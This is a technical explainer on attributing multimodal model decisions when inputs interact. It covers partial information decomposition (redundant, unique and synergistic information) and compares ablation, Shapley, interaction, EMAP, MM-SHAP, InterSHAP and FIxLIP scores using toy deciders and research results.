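# Attributing the decisions of multimodal models when their inputs interact

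## What does it mean for one input to drive a decision that several inputs shaped?

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that takes in more than one kind of data, such as images, text, sound or sensor readings, and combines them into a single output. A common type is the vision-language model, which receives a picture and text, often a question about the picture, and produces an answer. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts these into a form that a language model can take as input, and the language model processes them along with the words of the question. The two inputs mix in the language model, and the answer does not show which parts came from which input. Attribution is the attempt to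 work that out afterwards.

Researchers have long had reason to suspect that the picture sometimes contributes very little to a model's answer. As *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) recounts, Goyal and colleagues showed in 2017 that models trained on the first version of VQA, a large collection of questions about images, could answer correctly from the question text alone, which prompted a rebalanced version. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) reports that models can still answer over 15% of the items in existing visual benchmarks without an image. One cause is wording that hints at the answer. A question about what is unusual in the colour of a rose, for example, suggests that the colour is untypical. The picture's importance also varies greatly by task. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), Gemma4-31B scored 100% without the images on a multiple-choice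 task about volume with a fixed layout, but on other tasks removing the images lowered accuracy by up to 60 percentage points.

If a model answers correctly without the picture, the question was enough to produce the answer. The model may still have used the picture when it had one, because the picture could have supplied the same answer. If accuracy collapses without the picture, the model needed it, but perhaps only in combination with the question. Saying more exactly what "drove" the answer requires separating several ways in which an input can contribute.

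Suppose a photograph of a dog has the caption "Rex the dog turns three". Both the photograph and the caption show that the animal is a dog, so that information is redundant. Only the photograph shows the colour of the coat and only the caption gives the name, so each source (an input whose contribution is in question) also provides unique information. Now suppose the inputs are a photograph of a cluttered table and the question "What is to the left of the red cup?" The photograph alone doesn't determine the answer, because many questions could be asked about it, and neither does the question alone. Information about the answer that is available only from the two together is called synergy. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) gives the cleaner example of an encrypted letter and a second letter that explains how to decrypt it.

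Sarcasm is a more natural example, and models have had trouble detecting it. *MMoE* (2023) gives the example of a picture of a cold winter scene paired with text about a happy spring, where the sarcasm comes from the mismatch. ALBEF, an image-and-text model, had an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of about 89% when the picture and text were each sarcastic on their own, but about 24% when only their combination was sarcastic.

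Saying that an input "drove" a decision can mean that the input was enough to produce the decision, or that the decision could not have come out that way without it. With unique information, the two senses agree. With redundant information, either input is enough by itself, so neither is necessary. With synergy, the decision needs both inputs, so neither is enough by itself. The answer to which input drove a redundant or synergistic decision therefore depends on which sense is meant.

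### Counting contributions in bits

Information theory supplies the units. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, set out the standard definitions. Let Y be the target, the variable that the sources inform about; here that will usually be the model's own answer, whether or not it is correct. The entropy of Y measures how uncertain it is:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y))

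A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between a source X and the target is the drop in that uncertainty for someone who learns X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the entropy that remains in Y, averaged over the values of X. With two sources, I(X1,X2;Y) treats the pair as one big source. Conditional mutual information gives the further bits that X1 supplies to someone who already has X2:

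I(X1;Y|X2) = H(Y|X2) − H(Y|X1,X2)

All of these quantities are averages over a population of cases.

Four toy deciders show how the numbers vary. Each takes two inputs, X1 and X2, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and each input is 1 half the time. The inputs are independent, except in the second decider, where they are copies of each other. In a moderation system, for example, X1 could record whether a post's image shows a weapon and X2 whether its text contains a threat. The values for the second decider come from *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012), and the rest come from Timme and colleagues.

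| Decider | I(X1;Y) | I(X2;Y) | I(X1,X2;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X1 (ignores the text) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X1 = X2 = Y (duplicate inputs) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or (1 if the inputs differ) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND (1 only if both inputs are 1) | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 |

In the exclusive-or row, learning that X1 is 1 leaves the answer as uncertain as before, because X2 is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 and decides whether the inputs match. Either input alone gives no information about the answer, which is fully determined once both are known. A simple sarcasm detector works this way if it reports sarcasm when the mood of the picture and the mood of the text disagree.

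In the AND row, the answer is 1 in one case out of four, so H(Y) = ¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂(4/3) = 0.811 bits. If X1 is 0, the answer must be 0, so no uncertainty remains. If X1 is 1, the answer equals X2, so one bit remains. These cases are equally likely, so on average 0.5 bits remain, and X1 removes 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits. By symmetry, X2 removes the same amount. Together they remove all 0.811 bits. *Biological Information* (2020) also works through this arithmetic.

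### Three equations, four unknowns

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, turned the everyday categories into a formal framework, partial information decomposition (PID). It splits what two sources jointly convey about a target into four amounts, or atoms: redundant information R, unique information U1 and U2, and synergistic information S. Three equations tie the atoms to quantities that anyone can calculate from the probabilities:

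I(X1;Y) = R + U1

I(X2;Y) = R + U2

I(X1,X2;Y) = R + U1 + U2 + S

*Bits and Pieces* (Gutknecht, Wibral and Makkeh, 2020) explains these equations in terms of parts and wholes. The information X1 conveys by itself consists of R, which X2 also conveys, and U1, which X2 does not. The pair conveys R, U1, U2 and any information that neither source conveys by itself.

If no atom can be negative, the equations determine every atom for three of the toy deciders. When Y = X1, the second equation is R + U2 = 0, so R and U2 are both zero, U1 is 1 bit and S is zero. With duplicate inputs, subtracting the first equation from the third gives U2 + S = 0, so U2 and S are both zero and R is 1 bit. With exclusive-or, R, U1 and U2 are all zero, which leaves 1 bit of synergy.

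AND has four unknowns and three equations, and this time there are no zeros to settle the remaining values. If R is r, then U1 and U2 are each 0.311 − r and S is 0.189 + r, so any r from 0 to 0.311 satisfies all three equations with no negative atom. Researchers have published both ends of that range. *Quantifying synergistic information remains an unsolved problem* (2011) argues that two independent inputs share nothing and so have no redundant information, which puts 0.311 bits in each unique atom and 0.189 in synergy. Timme and colleagues, who use Williams and Beer's own definition of redundancy, get 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information, and 0.5 bits of synergy. The two results therefore disagree about whether the same decider, with the same probabilities, uses each input for something the other lacks.

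Conditional mutual information does not supply the missing equation. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) gives the identity I(X1;Y|X2) = U1 + S for vision and language, but this already follows from subtracting the second equation from the third. For AND, the conditional mutual information is 0.5 bits whatever r is.

What the three equations do fix is a difference. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives the co-information:

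I(X1;Y) + I(X2;Y) − I(X1,X2;Y) = R − S

Redundancy minus synergy comes to 0 for Y = X1, 1 for duplicate inputs, −1 for exclusive-or and −0.189 for AND. (Many authors use the opposite sign and call it interaction information.) The quantity is much older than PID, and its negative values puzzled people because it is hard to say what negative information would be. Williams and Beer explain that it combines two separate quantities and is negative when there is more synergy than redundancy. *Exploration of synergistic and redundant information sharing* (2014) notes that, as a result, standard information theory gives only this difference, not redundancy or synergy separately.

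Co-information is a net figure, so redundancy and synergy can cancel out in it. Griffith and Koch describe a target made up of a letter and a digit. Both sources, X1 and X2, carry the letter, while the digit is the exclusive-or of two further bits, one in each source. That gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy, and the co-information is zero. It is also zero in another of their examples, where the target is two independent bits, one from X1 and one from X2, which looks like two bits of unique information and nothing else. In both systems, the mutual information with the target is 1 bit for X1, 1 bit for X2 and 2 bits for the two sources together, so no formula based only on those three numbers can distinguish the systems.

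The framework therefore needs one more number from outside. This usually comes from a redundancy measure, a rule that fixes R, and the other atoms then follow by subtraction. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus. The shortfall grows with the number of sources. For a model that takes video, sound and text, Gutknecht and colleagues' count gives 18 atoms but only seven mutual informations, so eleven equations are missing.

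### Labels, answers and single decisions

The formulas don't specify what Y is, and leaving it vague causes much confusion. Y can be the correct labels in a dataset, in which case the atoms describe the task and no model is needed. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 75% of the information in VQA 2.0, the rebalanced question collection, is synergy. This is expected, because the dataset pairs the same question with different images that call for different answers.

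Using the correct labels as Y tells us little about any particular model, which may rely on patterns learned from the question text. To study a model, Y has to be the model's own answers. Liang and colleagues also did this, by replacing the labels with predictions. Across models that combined the inputs in ten different ways, the average synergy in the predictions ranged from 0.08 to 0.33, although the models had the same data to learn from. Xiu and colleagues use the model's output as the target and no correct labels, so they can profile a model even when it is confidently wrong. They present their results as descriptions of how models behave on four datasets and warn against reading them as properties of the datasets.

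A high score on a task that seems to need both inputs is weak evidence that the model gains from interactions between them. In *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, Hessel and Lee (2020) took strong models for seven image-and-text classification tasks and replaced each prediction with the sum of an image part and a text part, which removed any interaction between the two. In many cases accuracy hardly dropped, even where the more expressive models had beaten simpler ones, so their advantage must have come from something other than interactions. Work on Shapley values, which credit an input with its average marginal contribution over all orders of adding the inputs, makes a similar distinction. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right way to compute these values depends on whether they should be faithful to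 the model or to the data.

A profile of a model's answers also depends on the cases used to compute it. Suppose a model always reads the colour of a dog correctly, and half the dogs in a set of photographs are brown. If the question is always "Is the dog brown?", the answer depends only on the image, which supplies 1 bit of unique information. Now suppose half the questions, chosen at random, are instead "Is the dog some colour other than brown?" The answer becomes an exclusive-or of image and question, so the image alone supplies 0 bits and the whole bit counts as synergy. The model is the same in both cases, and so is its answer to any given photograph and question. Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, observe something like the first situation in real training data, where paraphrases of one prompt accompany many images and the useful information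 is in the images.

A separate question is why the model gave a particular answer to a particular person. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reserves the word "attribution" for splitting one prediction into contributions from its inputs, and distinguishes this from the causal question of what would happen if someone changed an input. The moderation system, for example, flags a post only when the image shows a weapon and the text contains a threat. If a post has neither, either the image or the text alone would have been enough to clear it. If it has a weapon but no threat, the text alone cleared it, although the image counted toward flagging it. If the post was flagged, both inputs were necessary. Someone appealing against a decision would care which of these reasons applied, but the figures of 0.311, 0.311 and 0.811 bits are averages for the whole system and are the same for every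 post.

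## Can ablation, Shapley and interaction scores tell synergy from redundancy?

Most attribution methods for multimodal models remove an input, run the model again and measure what changes, rather than using partial information decomposition. Three common scores come from this procedure. Each needs a payoff v, a number for what the model achieves with a given set of inputs. The payoff is v(1) with only the first input, v(2) with only the second, v(12) with both and v(∅) with neither.

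Leave-one-out ablation removes one input and keeps the other. The score for X1 is the resulting loss:

v(12) − v(2)

The Shapley value dates from 1953, when Lloyd Shapley proposed it as a fair way for the players in a cooperative game to share their winnings. It averages what X1 adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second:

½[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½[v(12) − v(2)]

With more inputs, the average covers every order in which they could be added. The inputs' Shapley values add up to the total gain over v(∅).

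The interaction score is the joint effect of the two inputs minus their separate effects:

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅)

Now let the payoff be mutual information with the target, so that v(1) is I(X1;Y), v(12) is I(X1,X2;Y) and v(∅) is 0. Substituting the three equations of partial information decomposition shows what each score contains. Ablating X1 gives U1 + S, the conditional mutual information. The Shapley value of X1 is U1 + (R + S)/2. The interaction score is S − R, which is the co-information with its sign reversed. For the four toy deciders, the results in bits are:

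| Decider | Ablation (X1, X2) | Shapley (X1, X2) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = X1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate inputs | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |
| Exclusive-or | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |
| AND | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.406, 0.406 | 0.189 |

The Shapley value gives each input 0.5 both for exclusive-or, which is all synergy, and for duplicate inputs, which are all redundancy. It adds redundancy and synergy together and splits the sum equally, so it can't separate them. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the same point for two models with identical responses. Each gets a credit of ½, although either could be dropped without loss.

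Ablation separates exclusive-or from duplicates, but it gives a duplicated input the same score as an ignored one. X2 gets 0 both when the decider never uses it and when it is a perfect copy of X1. Deleting every input that scores 0 is harmless in the first case, but in the second X1 also scores 0, so both copies would be deleted and all the information the decider relied on would be lost.

The interaction score does best on the pure cases, giving +1 for exclusive-or and −1 for duplicates. But it measures synergy minus redundancy, so for AND it is 0.189 whether the synergy is 0.189 bits or 0.5 bits.

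Using the scores together doesn't help. The Shapley value of X1 minus half the interaction score is v(1), and the Shapley value plus half the interaction score is the ablation score. Together, the scores therefore contain exactly the same information as the three mutual informations, which is one number fewer than we need to tell synergy from redundancy.

### One decision at a time

The payoff can also be the model's output for a single case. Then v(1) is the output when the model receives the real X1 and a stand-in for X2, called the baseline. For example, a post whose image shows a weapon and whose text contains a threat has the input (1,1), and the baseline for a missing input is 0. One moderation system flags a post only if it has both the weapon and the threat (AND), while another flags it if it has at least one of them (OR).

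| System | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Ablation | Shapley | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 |

Both systems flag the post, and in both, each input gets a Shapley value of 0.5. But the interaction score is +1 for the system where both inputs were necessary and −1 for the system where either was enough.

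The sign of the interaction score depends on which output the analyst tracks. Suppose the AND system clears a post with neither a weapon nor a threat, and the baseline is a post with both. Either real input is enough to lower the output from 1 to 0, so the inputs are redundant. But the interaction score is 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = +1, which looks like synergy. If the analyst tracks the score for the answer the system gave, "not flagged", the interaction score is −1, which correctly indicates redundancy.

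The choice of baseline can change the result completely. For the AND system at (1,1), a baseline post with a weapon but no threat gives all the credit to the text and none to the image, with an interaction score of 0. A baseline post with both a weapon and a threat makes every score 0, because replacing the inputs changes nothing. If the analyst sets each missing input by a coin flip and averages the outputs, each input has a Shapley value of 0.375 under AND, with an interaction of +0.25, and 0.125 under OR, with an interaction of −0.25.

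The interaction score for exclusive-or varies even more. When the score tracks the answer given, a baseline of zero makes it +2 at (1,1) but 0 at (1,0), where X1 receives all the credit. With coin-flip baselines, it is +0.5 for every input.

The same problem occurs in real models. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) computes Shapley values for six kinds of patient data against two baselines, a patient who is average in every respect and the average prediction over a sample of training patients. The Shapley values differ between the two baselines when the system fills in missing data with the training average. With the average patient as the baseline, a filled-in scan always has a Shapley value of zero because it is identical to the baseline scan.

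The interaction score also depends on the units of the output. Suppose a survival model adds 1 to a patient's log-risk for a bad scan and 1 for bad gene activity. On the log scale, the interaction is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. On the risk scale, the four outputs are 1, 2.72, 2.72 and 7.39, and the interaction is 2.95. *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP* (2026) uses log-risk for this reason.

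### Accuracy as the payoff, and EMAP

The oldest way to apply these ideas to multimodal models is to delete the image or the text and measure how far accuracy falls. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, point out two problems. If the model's answer is wrong with the image, it will usually be wrong without it, so the image scores zero even if the model used it but misread it. If the task is to decide whether a caption fits an image, a model that correctly rejects a cat caption for a dog picture will also reject the caption when the picture is missing, so the image again scores zero. They suspect that the reliance on accuracy is one reason earlier studies disagreed about whether models rely more on text or vision.

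Hessel and Lee's method, EMAP (empirical multimodally-additive projection), also uses accuracy but removes the interaction instead of an input. It runs the model on every text in the evaluation set paired with every image. The new prediction for a given pair is the average output for that text over all images, plus the average output for that image over all texts, minus the overall average. Hessel and Lee prove that this is the closest approximation to the model's outputs, in squared error, that can be made by adding a text term to an image term. If the new predictions are less accurate than the model's own, the model was gaining accuracy from interactions.

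EMAP passed its designers' checks. They built an artificial task in which the label depends on the product of two hidden vectors, one in each input. EMAP lowered a neural network's accuracy on this task from 99.0% to 53.8%, close to chance. It also lowered the accuracy of LXMERT, a transformer that combines text with detected image regions, from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA 2.0 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Both datasets contain image questions balanced to require both inputs. On the seven ordinary tasks mentioned earlier, the largest loss was 2.4 points of F1. EMAP needs N² model runs for N cases, so a sample of 500 needs 250,000.

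A model's accuracy can stay the same under EMAP even when its inputs interact. For AND with independent inputs, EMAP's additive version outputs 0.75 at (1,1), 0.25 at (1,0) and (0,1), and −0.25 at (0,0). With a cut-off of 0.5, these outputs give the right answers, so accuracy doesn't fall, although AND has at least 0.189 bits of synergy under any decomposition without negative atoms. Exclusive-or, by contrast, becomes 0.5 everywhere. Hessel and Lee note that additive models can fit 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two bits, all but exclusive-or and its negation. Larger problems are harder for additive models to fit. When Hessel and Lee sampled more than five million random logical circuits with three bits in each input, additive models fitted none of them perfectly.

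### Shares of the credit: MM-SHAP and InterSHAP

MM-SHAP, Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative to accuracy, estimates the Shapley value of each text token and image patch from the model's output when some of them are hidden. It replaces hidden tokens with a mask token and sets the pixels of hidden patches to zero. It then adds up the absolute Shapley values for the text and for the image and reports each sum as a share of the total. With p tokens and patches in all, the method runs the model on 2p + 1 random subsets, which took 2 to 15 seconds per image-caption pair on the hardware used in the paper.

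On matching captions from MSCOCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, the text's share was 35.5% for LXMERT, 50.3% for CLIP, which scores how well an image and a caption fit, and 57% to 64% for four versions of ALBEF. These differences are evidence against the idea that all such models neglect the same input. For LXMERT, the text's share rose to 62.8% when the captions were wrong. But a share of 50% doesn't show whether the model needed both inputs or could have used either, because the share would be 50% both for an exclusive-or, which needs both inputs, and for duplicate inputs, where either is enough.

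The shares also depend on how finely the analyst divides each input. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) warns that an input with many features can dominate because many small absolute values add up to a large one, so it also reports the average per feature. Parcalabescu and Frank had tried to avoid this problem by matching the number of image patches to the length of the text. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024) later extended MM-SHAP to four models that generate text. There, MM-SHAP can be used to compare the inputs' shares in an answer with their shares in the model's explanation of that answer.

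InterSHAP includes the interaction explicitly. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, treat each whole modality as a player and use the model's highest class probability as the payoff. To remove a modality, they swap in the same modality from other training cases and average the outputs. For two inputs, their formula comes down to:

InterSHAP = |interaction| / (|v(1) − v(∅)| + |v(2) − v(∅)| + |interaction|)

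A two-class model starts from a probability of about 0.5. If one input alone takes it to 1 and the other does nothing, the interaction share is 0%. If neither does anything alone but the two together take it to 1, the share is 100%. If either alone takes it to 1, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the share is 33%. The formula drops the sign, so it counts a third of this model's behaviour as interaction even though the two inputs are completely redundant.

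Wenderoth and colleagues tested the score on artificial data built around exclusive-or. For the exact function, it was 0.0% when one modality held all the information and 99.7% when the two had to be combined. For a trained neural network, it was 0.2% and 98.0% in the same two cases. It was 38.6% for the same kind of network trained on duplicated information and 57.8% for one trained on pure noise.

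In the duplicated case, networks trained on one modality alone reached F1 scores of 96.7 and 91.4, against 97.4 with both, so either input was nearly enough for the task. Yet the breakdown for the network with both inputs starts from 0.5 and adds 0.27 for one modality, 0.03 for the other and 0.19 for the interaction. The interaction is positive, as it would be with synergy. The network may have learned to combine two copies of the same information, but the swapping may also have contributed, and the score can't distinguish these explanations. An input swapped in from another example can contradict the one that stays, and the training data contained no such conflicts.

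Averaging can also hide interactions. The dataset-level version of InterSHAP averages the signed interactions before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects cancel. Suppose a model acts like AND on half its cases and like OR on the other half, with every case at (1,1) and a baseline of zero. The interactions of +1 and −1 average to zero, so the dataset-level score is 0%. The case-level scores are 100% for AND and 33% for OR, with an average of 67%. Wenderoth and colleagues chose to average first to keep noise from inflating the score, and they offer the case-level version for individual decisions.

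The interaction's share was mostly small on medical data. For a model that sorts blood-forming cells into four types by their RNA and proteins, it was between 0.4% and 1.9%, depending on where the network fused the inputs. It was much larger when the model predicted that a cell would become a B-cell, the rarest type. In those cases, the interaction accounted for 0.45 of an average rise in probability from 0.007 to 0.529. An average over the dataset would hide this because only 97 of the 7,132 cells were of that type. For predicting the mortality of intensive-care patients, the interaction's share was 11% to 12%. The computation is exact for a few modalities, but each added modality doubles the number of combinations.

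Developers now use InterSHAP to check whether new training methods produce more synergy. *InfMasking* (2026) reports that the InterSHAP score rose from 0.25% to 8.91% on MUTE and from 3.81% to 6.73% on MAMI, two meme datasets. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports a rise from 5.78% to 7.32% on a humour dataset and calls its results strong evidence of richer complementary interactions. The results are evidence of larger interactions, but without the sign, more redundant use of the inputs could produce the same rise. The glioma study keeps the sign and treats negative values as redundancy. *MSCR* (2026) adds a more direct check by counting how often the combined model is right when the predictors for sound and for video are both wrong.

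### Matching words to patches

CLIP-like models turn the image into one list of numbers and the caption into another, and output the similarity of the two. Nearly everything of interest is therefore in the interaction. Users want to know which word the model matched to which part of the picture, so a single number for the image is of little use. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) starts from the interaction score, with a black image and a row of padding tokens as the baselines, and divides it among all pairs of a word and an image patch.

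To do this, they move from the black image to the real one in 50 small steps and average how strongly each patch changes each of the image's numbers. They do the same for the caption, then multiply the two sets of averages. Apart from small numerical errors, the results for all pairs add up to the interaction score. This sum approximates the similarity itself only if the black image and the padding contribute almost nothing. The calculation requires the model to process the image and caption separately until the end, so it doesn't apply directly to models that mix them earlier, such as those that answer questions about pictures.

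In a test on photographs with boxes drawn around the objects, the patch with the strongest link to an object's name was inside the right box 79.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best competing method. Links between a word and its own object were positive in 97.1% of cases, and links to a different object in the picture were negative in 65.6%, so mismatches seem to lower the model's score for a caption, just as matches raise it. Moeller and colleagues warn that the attributions are not guaranteed to be faithful, partly because the method attributes to a layer inside the network, where each patch already contains information from its neighbours.

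FIxLIP, from Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, needs no derivatives. It hides random sets of patches and words, records the similarity each time, and finds the individual and pairwise effects that best reproduce all these results when added up. Each piece stays visible with a probability p that the analyst chooses. This replaces the Shapley value with a relative, the weighted Banzhaf value, which for two inputs is:

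(1 − p)[v(1) − v(∅)] + p[v(12) − v(2)]

At p = 0.5 this equals the Shapley value. At p = 0.7, each input to the AND decision above gets 0.7 and each input to the OR decision gets 0.3. The tie between AND and OR therefore comes from the Shapley value's equal weights. Breaking the tie this way means the values no longer add up to the total. Baniecki and colleagues raise p for a different reason. An image with most of its patches missing is unlike anything the model was trained on.

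Their clearest test puts up to four pictures of different objects in a grid, with a caption that names them all, and measures how much of the explanation links words to the right pictures. An explanation with random scores gets 0.25.

| Method | 1 object | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map (Grad-ECLIP) | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| FIxLIP, p = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Moeller and colleagues' method | 0.73 | 0.92 |

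With four objects, the gradient map was barely better than chance. Every object in the picture matters to the similarity, so an importance map highlights all of them without showing which word goes with which object. Moeller and colleagues' method did best on this test because it covers only links between words and image patches. It did worse than FIxLIP in a test of which pieces could be deleted without lowering the similarity. Baniecki and colleagues think it did worse because it leaves out individual effects and links within the same input.

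FIxLIP explanations can reveal which words a model links to which parts of an image. In one example, the strongest link was between the word "doll" and a patch containing the printed word "dollar". These explanations need much more computation than a gradient map, which takes about a second. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 tokens have 25,425 possible pairs, and the experiments used about two million combinations of masked inputs per explanation. Encoding images and texts separately and then combining them made this 5 to 20 times faster. *Explaining BiomedCLIP with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions Supported by Tree-Gram Parsing* (2026) applies the same approach to a medical model. *MultiSHAP* (2025) computes Shapley interactions between patches and words for question answering too, and interprets negative values as conflict or redundancy.

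### Gradients and attention

Gradient maps show how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The toy deciders can be written as x1·x2 for AND and x1 + x2 − x1·x2 for OR. At (1,1), the derivatives are 1 and 1 for AND and 0 and 0 for OR, the same as the ablation scores, so redundant inputs again look irrelevant. Integrated gradients, a popular refinement, averages the derivatives along a straight path from the baseline to the real input. This gives 0.5 and 0.5 for both deciders, the same as the Shapley values. Getting the interaction scores of +1 for AND and −1 for OR requires differentiating with respect to one input and then the other, which is in effect what Moeller and colleagues do.

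There is less reason to think that attention maps measure contributions at all. Attention weights determine how much a transformer draws on each position when it processes another, and they are never negative. Parcalabescu and Frank show that they fail to reflect words that lower a model's score, such as a wrong object in a caption. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which researchers altered attention weights without changing the predictions. The paper also argues that integrated gradients are noisy and sensitive to the baseline, and that MM-SHAP discards both direction and interaction.

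These maps can still be a starting point for pairwise scores. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) derives such scores from gradient and attention maps for CLIP-like models. On a grid test like the one above, the scores recovered links the original maps missed, often did better than established pairwise methods, and took much less time to compute.

### Four runs for one answer

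Several methods from the second half of 2026 go back to treating each input as a whole. With one image and one text, four runs give v(∅), v(1), v(2) and v(12), so no sampling is needed. The methods differ in how much of the result they report.

*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) explains the answers of vision-language models that reason in several steps. It masks the image, the text or both and measures how far the log-probability of the model's own output falls. It then divides the credit by Shapley value, so AND and OR at (1,1) would both be credited half to the image and half to the text. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) keeps three signed scores for a classifier: the effect of the image alone, of the text alone and of their combination. AND then scores 0, 0 and +1, and OR scores 1, 1 and −1, which distinguishes them much more clearly. The baselines are edited versions of the same image and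 text, found by searching for edits that change the decision, so the scores depend on the rules of that search.

*Lluna* (2026) shows why interactions should be measured separately. On one task with sound, pictures and subtitles, the subtitles had an average Shapley value of −0.007 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). Someone who looked only at that value might have dropped the subtitles as useless, but their interactions with both sound and pictures were positive, at about 0.029 nats each.

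The simplest approach compares the model's answers instead of using scores. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) runs a model on the same question with only input A, only input B, and both. If only A reproduces the joint answer (the one given with both inputs), A was decisive. If each does, either was enough, and if neither does, the model needed both. This method takes three runs and very closely matches the senses of "drove" set out earlier, but lucky guesses can make its results wrong. On an exclusive-or task, a model with one input can only guess, and two independent guesses will both match the joint answer a quarter of the time. In those cases, the rule would wrongly report that either input was enough.

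### The case for measuring the function

The scores discussed so far look like a poor substitute for separate values of R and S. Their defenders answer that the scores measure something different and, for many purposes, more useful. Parcalabescu and Frank stress that Shapley values depend only on the model's input and prediction, so they don't require labels or an estimate of how often each combination of inputs occurs. Wenderoth and colleagues similarly argue that decomposition describes the dataset more than the model's behaviour.

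The reply has merit. In the earlier example of a model that reads the colour of dogs, changing the mix of questions turned 1 bit of unique information into 1 bit of synergy, while the model and its answers stayed the same. The four outputs for a given photograph and question, with a fixed baseline, wouldn't change. And if the output can only be 0 or 1, and goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 with both inputs, v(1) and v(2) show whether only one input was enough by itself, each was, or neither was, so synergy and redundancy can't cancel out.

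The scores are only partly independent of a population, though. When Wenderoth and colleagues replace a removed input with inputs from other training cases, the score can change with the training set. Using a black image, a mask token or noise instead avoids this, but the score then depends on how the model handles inputs that may be rare or absent in its training data.

These scores also cannot distinguish between models that give the same output for every input, whichever baseline is used. For example, a model that outputs the average of AND and OR averages x1·x2 and x1 + x2 − x1·x2, which gives (x1 + x2)/2. Its output is therefore always the same as that of a model that adds half of each input. At (1,1), the four outputs used to compute the interaction score are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the score is 0 for both models. That could mean that synergy and redundancy have cancelled out, or that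 the inputs don't interact at all. Any difference between the two models is inside the network, and removing inputs and re-running the model would not reveal it.

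## How do the competing measures define redundant, unique and synergistic information?

Partial information decomposition leaves one quantity to be defined. Most measures define the redundancy R, but two of the best known start from unique information instead.

Of the four toy deciders, only AND really tests a measure, because the equations nearly determine the results for the others. Researchers therefore also use a fifth decider, the two-bit copy, whose output Y = (X1, X2) records both inputs. The inputs are independent, and each is 1 half the time. A moderation system works this way if it files each post under "weapon and threat", "weapon only", "threat only" or "neither", instead of flagging or clearing it.

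This is Griffith and Koch's target of two independent bits, so each input alone provides 1 bit about Y and the two together provide 2. The equations are then:

R + U1 = 1

R + U2 = 1

R + U1 + U2 + S = 2

The equations then give U1 = U2 = 1 − R and S = R, and any R from 0 to 1 satisfies them. If R is 0, the image supplies one bit, the text supplies another, and there is no redundancy or synergy. If R is 1, the image and the text supply the same bit, and a second bit is available only from the two combined. The original measure and one of the most popular ones both give R = 1, even though R = 0 looks obviously right, because the image is informative about weapons and the text about threats.

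### Comparing amounts

The simplest measure is the minimum rule, which *Redundancy and synergy in multivariate Gaussians via the Blackwell order* (2026) credits to a 2015 paper by Barrett:

R = min[I(X1;Y), I(X2;Y)]

Two sources can't share more information about the target than the weaker one has, and the rule sets R to that upper limit. If X2 is the weaker source, the other atoms are:

U2 = I(X2;Y) − I(X2;Y) = 0

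U1 = I(X1;Y) − I(X2;Y)

S = I(X1,X2;Y) − I(X1;Y)

Under the minimum rule, the weaker source never has any unique information, and if the sources tie, neither has any. For the two-bit copy, each source has 1 bit, so R = 1, U1 = U2 = 0 and S = 1. James, Emenheiser and Crutchfield (2018), in *Unique Information via Dependency Constraints*, set the rule aside for this reason. A study that uses the rule and reports that the image has no unique information has found only that the image alone was no more informative than the text alone.

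The rule is still common, and *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) lists it as a simple and widely used option. One reason is that Barrett designed it for Gaussian variables, which follow bell curves. According to Liardi and colleagues, when two Gaussian sources carry information about a single Gaussian number, the rule gives the same atoms as three more elaborate measures (I_min, I_red and BROJA, all described below). This agreement does not always extend to other kinds of data, as the two-bit copy shows.

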